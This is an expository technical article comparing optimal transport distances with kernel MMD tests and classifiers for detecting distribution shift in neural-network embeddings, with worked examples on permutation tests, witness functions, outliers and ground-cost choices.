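# Optimal transport for detecting distribution shift and out-of-distribution inputs in learned embeddings

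## Embeddings, distribution shift and two-sample tests

A machine-learning model is trained on one set of data and then used on another. If the two come from different probability distributions, the difference is called a distribution shift, and the model's accuracy can drop even though the software runs normally. For example, Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained an image network called ResNet-18 to classify scenes in overhead images from one public collection, then tested it on images of the same kinds of scene from another. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%.

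They could measure the drop because they had the correct answers for both collections. People who run a deployed model often don't have them, because labels arrive late or never (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). The usual practice is therefore to watch the input data instead, and optimal transport is one way to do that. It is the mathematical theory of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest cost, and that cost can serve as a distance between old inputs and new ones. The main alternatives are kernel tests, which compare points through a similarity function, and classifiers trained to tell old data from new.

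### What an encoder keeps and what it loses

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder can be part of another model. Almansour and Tonguz, for example, use the numbers their classifier computes just before its final layer. Each embedding is a point, so a batch of inputs becomes a cloud of points, and comparing two batches means comparing two clouds. The reference sample is the cloud from data known to be normal, and the current sample is the cloud from the data being checked.

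Raw inputs make poor clouds. Sentences of different lengths have no common coordinates at all. Images do, but a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels already has 3,072 of them, and sliding the same object a few pixels to the left changes a great many. There is also a statistical reason. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, note that kernel tests lose their ability to find differences as the number of dimensions grows. When they ran such a test on 100 images at a time, it caught 28% of their simulated shifts on raw pixels and 43% after the best of their encoders had cut each image to 32 numbers. Oddly, that encoder had never been trained; its weights were random. So at least some of the gain came from having fewer numbers, whatever those numbers meant. (When they tested each number separately instead, the output probabilities of a trained classifier did best.)

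An encoder discards information by mapping many different inputs to the same embedding. The input distribution can therefore change while the embedding distribution stays the same, and no test on the embeddings can detect that change. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are easy to construct but guess that they are very rare without an adversary.

A shift in the inputs can become too faint to detect in the embeddings without disappearing entirely. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a set of medical images in which the share of female patients went from 44% to 25%. Tests on embeddings from two encoders trained to classify images missed the change even with large samples. Tests using self-supervised encoders, which are trained on images without labels, did detect subtle shifts of this kind. This is probably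 because training a network to name a disease does little to preserve information about the patient's sex, while self-supervised training preserves more of the image's content. The choice of encoder therefore limits what optimal transport, or any other method, can detect.

### Batches and single inputs

Two-sample testing is easily confused with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A two-sample test checks whether a whole batch of inputs and the reference sample come from the same distribution, while OOD detection checks whether the reference distribution would plausibly produce anything like a single given input.

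A batch can shift even when no single input is out of distribution, as in the batch with fewer women, where every image was of an ordinary kind. Conversely, one photograph of a cat among a thousand X-rays is clearly out of distribution but barely changes the batch's distribution of embeddings. Between these extremes, *Failing Loudly* found that batches with only 10% of their images altered were hard to detect, and it suggests outlier detection as the better tool for them.

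A single-input detector can respond immediately because it doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill. Almansour and Tonguz compared existing software and found that tests on windows of 16 to 64 images generally detected the shift better than methods that scored one image at a time, which were quick but separated old images from new only moderately well. The two groups of tools used different methods and performance measures, so this ranking is rough.

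A simple way to test a single input is to flag it if its embedding lies far from the reference embeddings. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that, with encoders trained on labelled classes, this conflates distance in the embedding space with being out of distribution.

### Changes in inputs, in classes and in labels

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution of an input x and its correct label y has changed.

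- Covariate shift: the inputs change, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. A hospital buys a new scanner.
- Label shift: the proportions of the classes, p(y), change, while each class goes on looking as it did, so p(x|y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) itself changes. Users of an email service start to count a newsletter as spam that they used to read.

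Unlabelled embeddings contain only the information about x that the encoder keeps. Within that limit, they can reveal covariate shift directly and label shift indirectly. If sick patients go from 5% to 20% of the total, their region of the embedding space becomes denser, and a test can detect this if the encoder separates sick patients from healthy ones. A classifier trained for the diagnosis learns to separate them, which is why *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* looks for changes in prevalence in the diagnostic model's outputs. The same kind of encoder failed to reveal the change in patients' sex, so no one encoder is best for every shift.

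In concept shift, the emails can stay the same while users' opinions of them change. The two clouds then have the same distribution, so no distance between them can detect the change, and only labels can reveal it.

Detecting a shift in the cloud of embeddings does not identify its cause. A region may become denser because more patients are sick or because a scanner makes healthy patients look sick. Leest and colleagues add that a change in the population and a fault in the software that prepares the model's inputs can produce the same shift in the data, and that an operator cannot tell from detecting the shift how it affects the model.

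### Null hypothesis, power and false alarms

The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that the reference and current samples come from exactly the same distribution. The test computes a number, the test statistic, from the two samples and rejects the null hypothesis when that number is larger than chance would readily produce. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of the errors, in which a type I error, or false alarm, is rejecting a true null hypothesis and a type II error, or miss, is failing to reject a false one. The power of a test is the probability of an alarm when there is a shift, or one minus the probability of a miss.

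The operator picks the false alarm rate in advance, usually 5%, and wants as much power as possible at that rate. A monitor that runs one test an hour at 5% will average more than one false alarm a day when nothing is wrong.

An alarm is false only if the two samples come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* compared the official training and test portions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and its statistical test raised an alarm. The sixes in the training portion leaned slightly to the right, so the alarm was correct, although the difference had no worrying effect on the classifier. Given enough data, a good test will reject the null hypothesis even over differences that don't matter in practice.

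Failing to detect a shift is also weak evidence that there was none. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, show two clearly different distributions that a classifier could not tell apart at all because it had too few samples to learn from. Without some idea of the test's power, "no shift detected" may just mean that the batch was small.

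### The permutation test

How large must a distance be before it counts? Zero is the wrong benchmark. Two finite samples from one distribution almost never coincide, and a transport distance cannot go below zero, so the accidental differences have no way to cancel out. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, stresses that the Wasserstein distance W1, the mean distance moved under the cheapest transport plan, is therefore positive on average even when nothing has shifted. How positive depends on the data, and the permutation test finds out from the data themselves:

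1. Compute the distance between the reference sample, of n points, and the current sample, of m points.
2. Pool all n + m points and drop the record of which sample each came from.
3. Deal the pool at random into one group of n points and one of m, and compute the distance between the groups.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say B times.
5. Count the shuffles, k, whose distance is at least as large as the original one. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). Raise an alarm if it is at or below the chosen false alarm rate.

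Suppose 9 of 500 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original. Then p = (9 + 1)/(500 + 1), or about 0.02, and a test at the 5% level detects a shift.

If there is no shift, the true division of the points into two groups is equivalent to another random split, so its distance has no tendency to rank near the top. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the false alarm rate then stays at or below the chosen level for any test statistic and any sample size. They also show that the 1 in the formula for p is needed because without it p could be zero under a true null hypothesis. Hung's simulations agree with the theory, with alarms in 4.4% to 5.1% of no-shift runs at a nominal 5%. A badly chosen distance reduces the test's power but does not cause extra false alarms.

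The same reasoning applies to a single new input. Every point, including the new one, gets a score for how unusual it is, and p is the share of all these points that score at least as high as the new one. With 999 reference points, the smallest possible p is 1/1000.

The permutation test assumes that under the null hypothesis the points are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but data from a running system often aren't. For example, 64 consecutive frames from one drone flight resemble each other, so their embeddings occupy a small region of the reference cloud. Shuffling spreads them across both samples, so the original distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, and the test raises an alarm even though the flight is normal. Hung meets the same problem in surveys where each person answers several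 questions, and recommends shuffling whole respondents instead of single answers. The fix is less clear for streams of data, and *Failing Loudly* lists correlation between neighbouring time steps among its open problems.

The encoder can also break exchangeability, because a network may embed its training examples differently from new ones, even if both come from the same source. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by fitting their encoders on one part of the data and taking the reference sample from another.

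### Witness functions

The permutation test works with any statistic, so we can compare the methods by their power. Each method looks for a witness function, which assigns every embedding a number whose average differs between the two samples. For example, brightness is a witness function if it averages 0.7 over the reference sample and 0.4 over the current one. The methods all look for a function with a large gap between these averages.

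The search must be limited to certain functions. If two clouds have no point in common, some function always equals one million on every reference point and zero on every current point, and its gap is one million whether or not the distributions differ. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) treats a family of distances as the largest gap that a permitted class of functions can achieve, where only the class changes from one distance to another.

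For W1, the class contains every function whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. A small example illustrates that this agrees with the definition based on moving mass. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with reference points at 0 and 1 and current points at 2 and 5. An optimal plan moves 0 to 2 and 1 to 5, a mean distance of 3. The function h(x) = x, which belongs to the class, averages 0.5 on the reference points and 3.5 on the current ones, which is also a gap of 3. (W2, which is based on squared distances, has no such simple form.) For the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the usual kernel distance, the class contains functions built by adding up kernel similarities to chosen points, with a cap on their overall size.

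A classifier learns its witness function from examples. Kübler and colleagues label reference points 1 and current points 0, then use a learning program to fit a function to the labels by least squares. When the two samples are the same size, the ideal function gives the probability that a point came from the reference sample.

This flexibility requires more data, because a learned function will show a gap on the points it was trained on even without a shift. W1 and MMD also fit their best function to the data being compared, but the permutation test repeats that search in every shuffle, so the shuffled distances are inflated as well. Doing the same with a network would mean retraining it hundreds of times, which takes a lot of compute. The common solution is to learn the witness on one half of the data and measure its gap on the other half, where it is enough to shuffle the witness values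 already computed. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) still uses this split to control false alarms.

Once a witness is fixed, its power is easy to work out. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, derive the approximation

power ≈ Φ(√N · r − z)

where N is the number of held-out points in both samples together, r is the gap divided by a measure of the witness's spread, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a false alarm rate of 5%. Take two samples of equal size and a witness whose averages differ by a fifth of its standard deviation, which makes r equal to 0.1. With 50 points in each sample the power is about 26%. With 500 in each it is about 94%. A better witness raises r and so reaches the same power with fewer points.

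## The case for optimal transport distances

Advocates of optimal transport like it because it measures how far points must move to turn one sample into the other, not just whether the samples differ. This dependence on distance also leads to the main objections, which are that a few points that move very far can dominate the result and that someone has to choose how to measure distance between embeddings.

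### The linear program

Take n reference points x₁, …, xₙ and m current points y₁, …, yₘ. Each reference point starts with mass 1/n, and each current point must end up with mass 1/m. The problem involves two tables, both with n rows and m columns:

- The cost matrix C, which we compute from the embeddings. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from xᵢ to yⱼ. The rule that produces these entries, such as Euclidean distance, is the ground cost.
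- The transport plan P, which we have to find. Its entry Pᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ.

A plan is valid if it moves no negative mass, empties every reference point and fills every current point exactly. The task is therefore to

minimise Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

subject to Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = 1/n for every i, and Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ = 1/m for every j.

The total cost and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, and standard solvers find its exact minimum. With 1,000 reference points and 200 current points, it has 200,000 unknowns and 1,200 sum constraints.

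The two samples can differ in size because a plan may split the mass of a point. With two reference points and three current ones, each reference point holds 1/2 of the mass and each current point must receive 1/3, so a reference point can fill one current point and half-fill another. Peyré and Cuturi (2018) show in *Computational Optimal Transport* that when the samples are the same size, some optimal plan pairs the points one to one. They also note that there are too many pairings to search through directly, with more than 10¹⁰⁰ for two samples of 70 points.

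The Wasserstein distances come from choosing C. Let Dᵢⱼ be the distance between xᵢ and yⱼ. Then

W1 = min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ and W2 = √(min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ²),

where both minima run over all valid plans. Squaring makes one long move cost more than several short ones that add up to the same length, so the best plan for W2 can differ from the best plan for W1.

Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 for a worker moving earth, and required all the earth at one spot to go to a single destination. Leonid Kantorovich, who was studying how to plan production and transport, dropped that requirement around 1940, which gave the linear program. Computer scientists began using W1 to compare images in the 1990s and called it the "earth mover's distance".

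### A worked example

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with reference points at 0, 1 and 2 and current points at 1, 2 and 6. The cost matrix for W1 is:

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| from 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| from 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

On a line, pairing the points in sorted order is always optimal, so no solver is needed. Here 0 goes to 1, 1 goes to 2 and 2 goes to 6, so W1 = (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Another plan leaves the points at 1 and 2 where they are and sends 0 to 6, which also gives 6/3 = 2. For W2, the sorted plan is better: it gives √(18/3), or about 2.4, while the other plan gives √(36/3), or about 3.5.

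If the current point at 6 moves to 60, the average distance under the sorted plan becomes (1 + 1 + 58)/3, so W1 rises from 2 to 20.

By contrast, the move doesn't change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a classical measure for one-dimensional samples. This statistic is the largest gap, over all numbers t, between the shares of the two samples that lie at or below t. In the original example, the gap is 1/3 for every t from 0 up to 6 and zero elsewhere. After the move, the gap is 1/3 for every t from 0 up to 60, but its largest value is still 1/3.

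W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. This area is 1/3 × 6 = 2 before the move and 1/3 × 60 = 20 after it. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, describe transport as measuring "horizontal" discrepancies for this reason. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures only the largest vertical gap between the curves.

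### From moving costs to a witness function

W1 is both the lowest moving cost and the largest gap that a permitted witness function can achieve. Peyré and Cuturi explain the link between the two definitions with a story about prices. A contractor offers to do the moving and charges fᵢ per unit to collect from xᵢ and gⱼ per unit to deliver to yⱼ. The customer refuses if any pair has fᵢ + gⱼ > Cᵢⱼ, because moving that mass directly would be cheaper. Within those limits the contractor wants to

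maximise (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ + (1/m) Σⱼ gⱼ.

The contractor's highest possible bill turns out to equal the customer's lowest possible cost. This is the dual form of the linear program.

In the example with the point at 6, suppose the collection prices are 2, 1 and 0 and the delivery prices are −1, 0 and 4. (Negative prices are allowed and act as discounts.) The collection and delivery prices for any pair of points add up to no more than the distance between them, and the bill is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 + (−1 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2, which equals W1.

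When the cost is a distance, we can merge the two price lists into one function, defined at every point z of the embedding space:

h(z) = the smallest value of d(z, yⱼ) − gⱼ over all current points yⱼ.

With the prices above, the witness function is h(z) = 2 − z for every z between 0 and 6. It averages 1 over the reference points and −1 over the current ones, so the gap is 2.

No permitted function can do better. If h never changes by more than the distance between two points, then moving a unit of mass from x to y changes its value of h by at most d(x, y). Averaged over a whole plan, the change in h is the gap between the two samples, and it cannot exceed the cost of the plan. That holds for the cheapest plan too, so every gap is at most W1. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem adds that some h reaches this limit:

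W1 = max over h of (average of h over the reference sample − average of h over the current sample), where |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y.

W1 can detect that a cloud has spread out even if its centre hasn't moved, because the witness doesn't have to be a straight line. If the reference points are at 4 and 6 and the current points are at 0 and 10, both samples average 5, so comparing averages detects no shift. But W1 is 4, and h(x) = |x − 5| is a witness, averaging 1 on the reference sample and 5 on the current one.

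### Samples that do not overlap

Many measures of difference compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same point, so they have trouble when the distributions share no points. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) popularized the standard example, two parallel line segments a distance θ apart with probability spread evenly along each. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) calculates three measures for this example. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, is infinite whenever θ is not zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a version that stays finite, equals log 2 for every nonzero θ, while W1 equals θ.

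This matters even when the distributions still overlap. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) finds that as two identical bell curves move apart, the Jensen–Shannon divergence levels off near log 2, while W1 keeps growing with the distance between their centres.

Two samples of embeddings almost never share a point, because embeddings are vectors of real numbers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the samples is then infinite, even when both come from the same distribution, unless the points are first sorted into bins or smoothed into a density. Optimal transport distances can be computed directly from the raw points, without either step.

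*Wasserstein GAN* is about training a network to generate images, where a measure that stays flat gives the network no direction in which to improve. Someone monitoring a model doesn't need that direction. If two reasonably large clouds of embeddings have separated completely, a kernel test or a classifier should raise an alarm too. Transport also measures how far apart the clouds are, giving a larger value when they are ten units apart than when they are one unit apart. This is useful for ranking alarms or following a slow drift, but less useful for deciding whether to raise an alarm.

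### The triangle inequality

For any three samples A, B and C, the Wasserstein distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For W1, this is because an optimal plan for moving A onto B, followed by one for moving B onto C, carries A onto C, and going directly is never longer than going by way of B.

If W1 is 2.0 between the reference sample and last month's data, and 0.5 between last month's data and this month's, then W1 between the reference sample and this month's data must be from 1.5 to 2.5. These bounds follow from the triangle inequality, without solving another linear program. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not satisfy that inequality, so it does not give such bounds.

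The triangle inequality is a modest advantage. MMD obeys it too, so it doesn't favour transport over kernel tests. It also can't replace a direct comparison with the reference sample, because ten monthly steps of 0.5 could add up to a drift of 5 or cancel out altogether.

### What the transport plan reveals

The linear program produces the plan as well as the distance, which gives an operator more to act on than a single number. If the reference images are tagged by camera, adding up Pᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ over all reference images from one camera gives that camera's share of the total distance. If the current images have tags too, adding up Pᵢⱼ for each pair of groups gives the mass moved from each reference group to each current group. Most rival statistics don't match individual points this way.

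W2² also has a simpler breakdown, as the squared distance between the two sample means plus the squared W2 that remains after shifting the clouds so that their means coincide. In the six-point example, W2² is 6. The means are 1 and 3, so the difference in means contributes 4 and the change of shape contributes the other 2. An operator can therefore distinguish a cloud that has moved as a whole from one that has changed shape.

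However, the optimal plan minimizes the total mass times distance moved, which may not reflect what caused the shift. In the hospital example, sick patients go from 5% to 20% of the total. If the healthy and sick regions of the embedding space are 10 units apart and look the same as before, the plan moves 15% of the mass from the healthy region to the sick one, and W1 is 1.5. This looks as though healthy patients became sick, when in fact different people came to the hospital.

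Ties are another reason for caution. In the six-point example, four of the six possible pairings are optimal for W1. In one of them every point moves, and in another a single point accounts for all the movement. A solver returns one of these plans without indicating that others exist. Exact ties are unusual in real embeddings, but near-ties are a risk. When they occur, a small change in the data can change the plan a lot while barely changing the distance.

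### Comparing datasets with labels

If the data have labels, the ground cost can take them into account, but it is hard to define how far apart two labels are. For example, there is no obvious distance between "seven" in a set of digits and "handbag" in a set of clothing pictures.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, solve this by representing each label by the cloud of inputs that carry it. The distance between two labels is the Wasserstein distance between their clouds. The cost of moving a labelled point (x, y) to another labelled point (x′, y′) then has two parts:

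cost = [d(x, x′)ᵖ + Wₚ(cloud of y, cloud of y′)ᵖ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, the cost is the distance between the inputs plus the distance between the classes. An outer transport problem uses these costs to compare the two datasets, so one transport problem is nested inside another.

For example, an email dataset might contain equal numbers of personal emails, newsletters and scams, with embeddings 0, 4 and 10. In the reference data, users label the first two kinds "wanted" and scams "spam". Later they start to label newsletters "spam" too. The emails themselves are the same, so the ordinary W1 is zero, but the label-aware distance with p = 1 is positive and detects this concept shift. The "wanted" cloud has changed from {0, 4} to {0}, a distance of 2, and the "spam" cloud has changed from {10} to {4, 10}, a distance of 3. Newsletters go from the old "wanted" cloud to the new "spam" cloud, a distance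 of 5. The optimal plan leaves every email in place, so only these label distances contribute, and their average is (2 + 5 + 3)/3, or about 3.3.

The method does not use the names of the labels, so it can compare datasets with no classes in common. For the same reason, it cannot detect one kind of concept shift. If everyone swapped the labels "wanted" and "spam", each cloud of points would stay the same and only its label would change, so the distance would be zero.

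Solving a transport problem for every pair of classes takes a lot of computing, so Alvarez-Melis and Fusi replace each class's cloud with a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and covariance. W2 between two Gaussians has an exact formula. In one dimension it is

W2² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

The shortcut never gives a larger dataset distance than the full calculation with p = 2. It can give a smaller one, because it ignores any difference between classes beyond their means and covariances. (*Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) develops a cheaper alternative.)

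When they compared MNIST with USPS, a collection of digits from US mail, the optimal plan mostly matched each digit with the same digit, although the method had no information about which classes corresponded. They then tested whether the distance predicts how much training on one image collection helps with another. They trained a small network on the first collection, retrained its last layers on the second, and compared its error with that of a network trained only on the second. Transfer generally worked better between closer collections. By their measure, the closest collection to MNIST was a set of handwritten letters rather than USPS, and training on the letters did help most with MNIST. They found a similar correlation for seven text datasets, using sentence embeddings from the language model BERT.

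These results are encouraging, but they come from few datasets, and Alvarez-Melis and Fusi deliberately left the model and its loss function out of the distance. For monitoring, the larger obstacle is the shortage of labels for current data. An operator could use the model's own predictions instead, but a shift can make those predictions less reliable.

### Outliers and unmoved mass

Moving one point from 6 to 60 multiplied W1 by ten. W2 grew even more, from about 2.4 to 33.5. Critics can fairly say that a distance between samples shouldn't depend so heavily on one of six points.

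The permutation test doesn't remove the problem, because outliers can destroy its power. Suppose the reference sample has nine points at 0 and one at 1000, and the current sample has nine points at 10 and one at 1000. The two outliers match each other, so W1 = 9 × 10/10 = 9. But about 9 in 19 random shuffles put both outliers in the same group, which raises W1 to about 200. The p-value is therefore about 0.47, and the test misses the shift even though 90% of the points moved. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.9 here, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand reaches that value, so a permutation test using it would detect the shift.

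The usual reply is to relax the rule that all the mass must move. There are two common ways to do it.

Unbalanced transport lets a plan leave mass unmoved in exchange for a penalty. In a simple version, a single penalty of λ covers each unit of reference mass left behind and the matching unit of current mass left unfilled. An optimal plan then never needs a move longer than λ, so the result is the same as replacing every distance d with min(d, λ). With λ = 20 in the example above, the true distance is still 9, but a stray point can add at most 2 to a shuffled distance, so the p-value drops to about 0.007.

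In partial transport, the plan moves only a chosen share s of the mass and leaves out the rest without penalty. When the two stray points in the same example land in the same group, a plan with s = 0.9 can leave out only one of them, and the test still fails. With s = 0.8, the plan can leave out both, and the test works.

Both methods add a parameter, and a poor choice can hide differences between samples. With a cap of λ = 5, the distance in the six-point example is 5/3 whether the far point is at 6 or at 60, so beyond the cap it loses the sensitivity to distance that made transport attractive. Partial transport with s = 2/3 gives zero in both cases, because it keeps the points at 1 and 2 in place and ignores the others. It can therefore give zero for samples that plainly differ, and it can violate the triangle inequality, which the capped distance satisfies.

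An operator can set λ from older data not used in the test. The operator can also set it from the pooled points, because shuffling doesn't change the pool. Trying many values and keeping the one with the smallest p-value would cause extra false alarms, unless every shuffle repeats the same search.

A cap can also hide real faults. If a failing camera sends 1% of its embeddings 1000 units away, W1 rises by about 10. With the per-point distance capped at 20, it rises by only about 0.2, which may be too small to distinguish from noise. Whether to use a cap depends on whether the operator wants to ignore rare, extreme inputs or detect them.

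### The choice of ground cost

Bischoff and colleagues cite as an advantage of Wasserstein distances that calculating them doesn't rely heavily on tuning choices. That is fair for the solver, but a transport distance extends a distance between points to a distance between samples, so its value depends on which distance between points the user chooses.

Euclidean distance and cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) are common choices for comparing embeddings, and they can give very different results. The embeddings (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a Euclidean distance of 9 but a cosine distance of zero, because they point in the same direction. If a change in lighting makes embeddings longer without changing their direction, optimal transport detects the shift with Euclidean distance but not with cosine distance.

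Cosine distance also breaks the triangle inequality. For three vectors at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, each neighbouring pair is about 0.29 apart, but the outer two are 1 apart, which is more than the sum of the two steps. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the triangle inequality for Wasserstein distances from the triangle inequality for the ground distance, so its proof doesn't cover cosine costs. Scaling every embedding to length 1 and using W2 fixes this easily. Between vectors of length 1, squared Euclidean distance is twice cosine distance, so both costs give the same optimal plans. The scaling also limits the influence of outliers, because no move can be longer than 2.

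Rescaling the coordinates matters too. Multiplying every coordinate by ten multiplies W1 and every shuffled distance by ten, so the p-value stays the same. But multiplying only some coordinates can reverse a ranking. For example, if a reference cloud is centred on (0, 0), a shift to (0, 4) is larger than a shift to (3, 0). If the first coordinate normally varies by 1 and the second by 10, dividing each by its normal variation changes those shifts to 0.4 and 3, so the second is now larger. Both rankings are valid. Dividing makes the distance reflect how unusual a change is compared with ordinary variation, while the raw coordinates keep whatever importance the encoder's training gave them.

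An extreme choice is to set the ground cost to 1 for every move, regardless of its length. The transport distance then equals the total variation distance, which measures only how much probability the two distributions do not share. It is always 1 for two samples with no point in common. All the geometric information in a transport distance therefore comes from the ground cost.

No choice of formula guarantees that distances between embeddings reflect differences in meaning. In the medical images where the share of women fell from 44% to 25%, a transport plan has to move at least 19% of the mass from female patients to male ones. This adds roughly 0.19 times the distance between the two groups' embeddings to the transport distance. If the encoder puts men and women almost in the same place, that contribution is nearly zero, however important the change is to the hospital. An encoder that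 responds strongly to a logo in the corner of the image can also produce a large distance from a harmless change.

Advocates can partly answer this objection. If the operator fixes the ground cost in advance, a poor choice doesn't cause extra false alarms in a permutation test. Kernel tests also depend on a measure of similarity between points, so switching to them doesn't avoid the problem. A classifier has an advantage because it can learn from the data which directions matter.

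The raw distance is hard to interpret on its own, and a W1 of 3 from one encoder can't be compared with a W1 of 3 from another. A practical remedy is to draw many pairs of samples from normal data, with the same sizes as the samples in the test, and record the distance between each pair. A distance of 3 is unremarkable if these pairs are typically 2.8 apart, but it is six times the normal level if they are typically 0.5 apart.

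## The case for kernel tests

A transport distance can grow without limit as a single point moves away from the rest. Most kernel tests replace the distance between two points with a similarity that runs from 0 to 1, so one point can change the result only a little. Advocates of kernel tests also value them because the statistic is simple to compute and well studied.

### Kernels and the MMD estimator

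A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice for embeddings is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)² / 2σ²),

where d is Euclidean distance and σ is the bandwidth. Similarity is 1 for identical points, 0.61 for points one bandwidth apart and 0.01 for points three bandwidths apart.

A kernel k must be symmetric and positive definite. Positive definite means that the sum of cᵢcⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, for any points zᵢ and weights cᵢ. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) explains that every such kernel has a map φ that turns a point into a list of features, often infinitely long, such that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average feature lists of the two distributions.

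Nobody has to compute the features, because the squared distance expands into averages of kernel values. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, estimate it from n reference points and m current points as A + B − 2C, where

- A = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / n(n − 1), over all i ≠ j, is the average similarity between two different reference points.
- B = Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / m(m − 1), over all i ≠ j, is the average similarity between two different current points.
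- C = Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / nm, over all i and j, is the average similarity between a reference point and a current point.

If both samples come from one distribution, A, B and C have the same expected value, so the estimate averages zero, whereas W1 is positive on average even without a shift. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) adds that the kernel estimator has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator. Because it is unbiased, it is sometimes negative. A biased version also counts each point's similarity to itself in A and B. This version is never negative because it equals the exact squared distance between the average features of the two samples.

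A kernel test computes the kernel values for the pooled points once. Each shuffle then changes only which values go into which average, whereas a transport test has to solve a new linear program for every shuffle.

### Characteristic kernels

Some kernels miss certain shifts completely. If the embeddings are single numbers and k(x, y) = xy, the only feature is the number itself, so MMD compares only the means. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are. A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel, exp(−d/σ), are both characteristic.

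A kernel that depends only on the difference x − y is a mixture of waves, in which low frequencies respond to the broad outline of a distribution and high frequencies to fine detail. Sriperumbudur et al. prove in *Injective Hilbert Space Embeddings of Probability Measures* that such a kernel is characteristic exactly when no band of frequencies is missing. They warn that some distributions may still be hard to separate in finite samples, even with a characteristic kernel. A Gaussian kernel, for example, contains every frequency but gives the high ones very little weight.

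No test can avoid this problem entirely. Gretton and colleagues describe a distribution that puts equal probability on m² points drawn from the reference distribution. If m is 100, a sample of 100 from those 10,000 points has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats, and a sample without repeats is indistinguishable from one drawn from the reference distribution.

The guarantee also covers only the embeddings. *USAD* (2026) notes that computing MMD with a kernel k on the outputs of a network f is the same as computing it on the raw inputs with the kernel k(f(x), f(y)). If f maps different inputs to the same embedding, this combined kernel is not characteristic, even if k is.

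### Outliers and distant points

In the six-point example, the reference points are 0, 1 and 2 and the current points are 1, 2 and 6. The points 1 and 2 appear in both samples and cancel out. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the biased squared MMD is therefore

(2 − 2k(0, 6))/9 ≈ 0.222.

Since k(0, 6) is already almost zero, moving the 6 to 60 leaves the result at 0.222, while W1 rises from 2 to 20. (The unbiased estimate is about −0.227 in both cases, because three points per sample are too few to estimate anything well.)

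The witness function shows why. For MMD, it is proportional to a point's average similarity to the reference sample minus its average similarity to the current sample. Here it has a peak at 0, a dip of equal size at 6, and values close to zero elsewhere. Moving the point at 6 to 60 moves the dip without deepening it. The witness for W1 slopes all the way from 0 to the far point, so the difference between its values at those two points keeps growing as the far point moves away.

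This makes MMD robust to outliers. In the earlier example of nine points moving from 0 to 10, one stray point at 1000 in each sample made the W1 test miss the shift. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10, only 4 of the 184,756 possible splits give an MMD as large as the original, so the test detects the shift. Transport needed an added cap on distances to detect it, but a Gaussian kernel already limits the effect of large distances.

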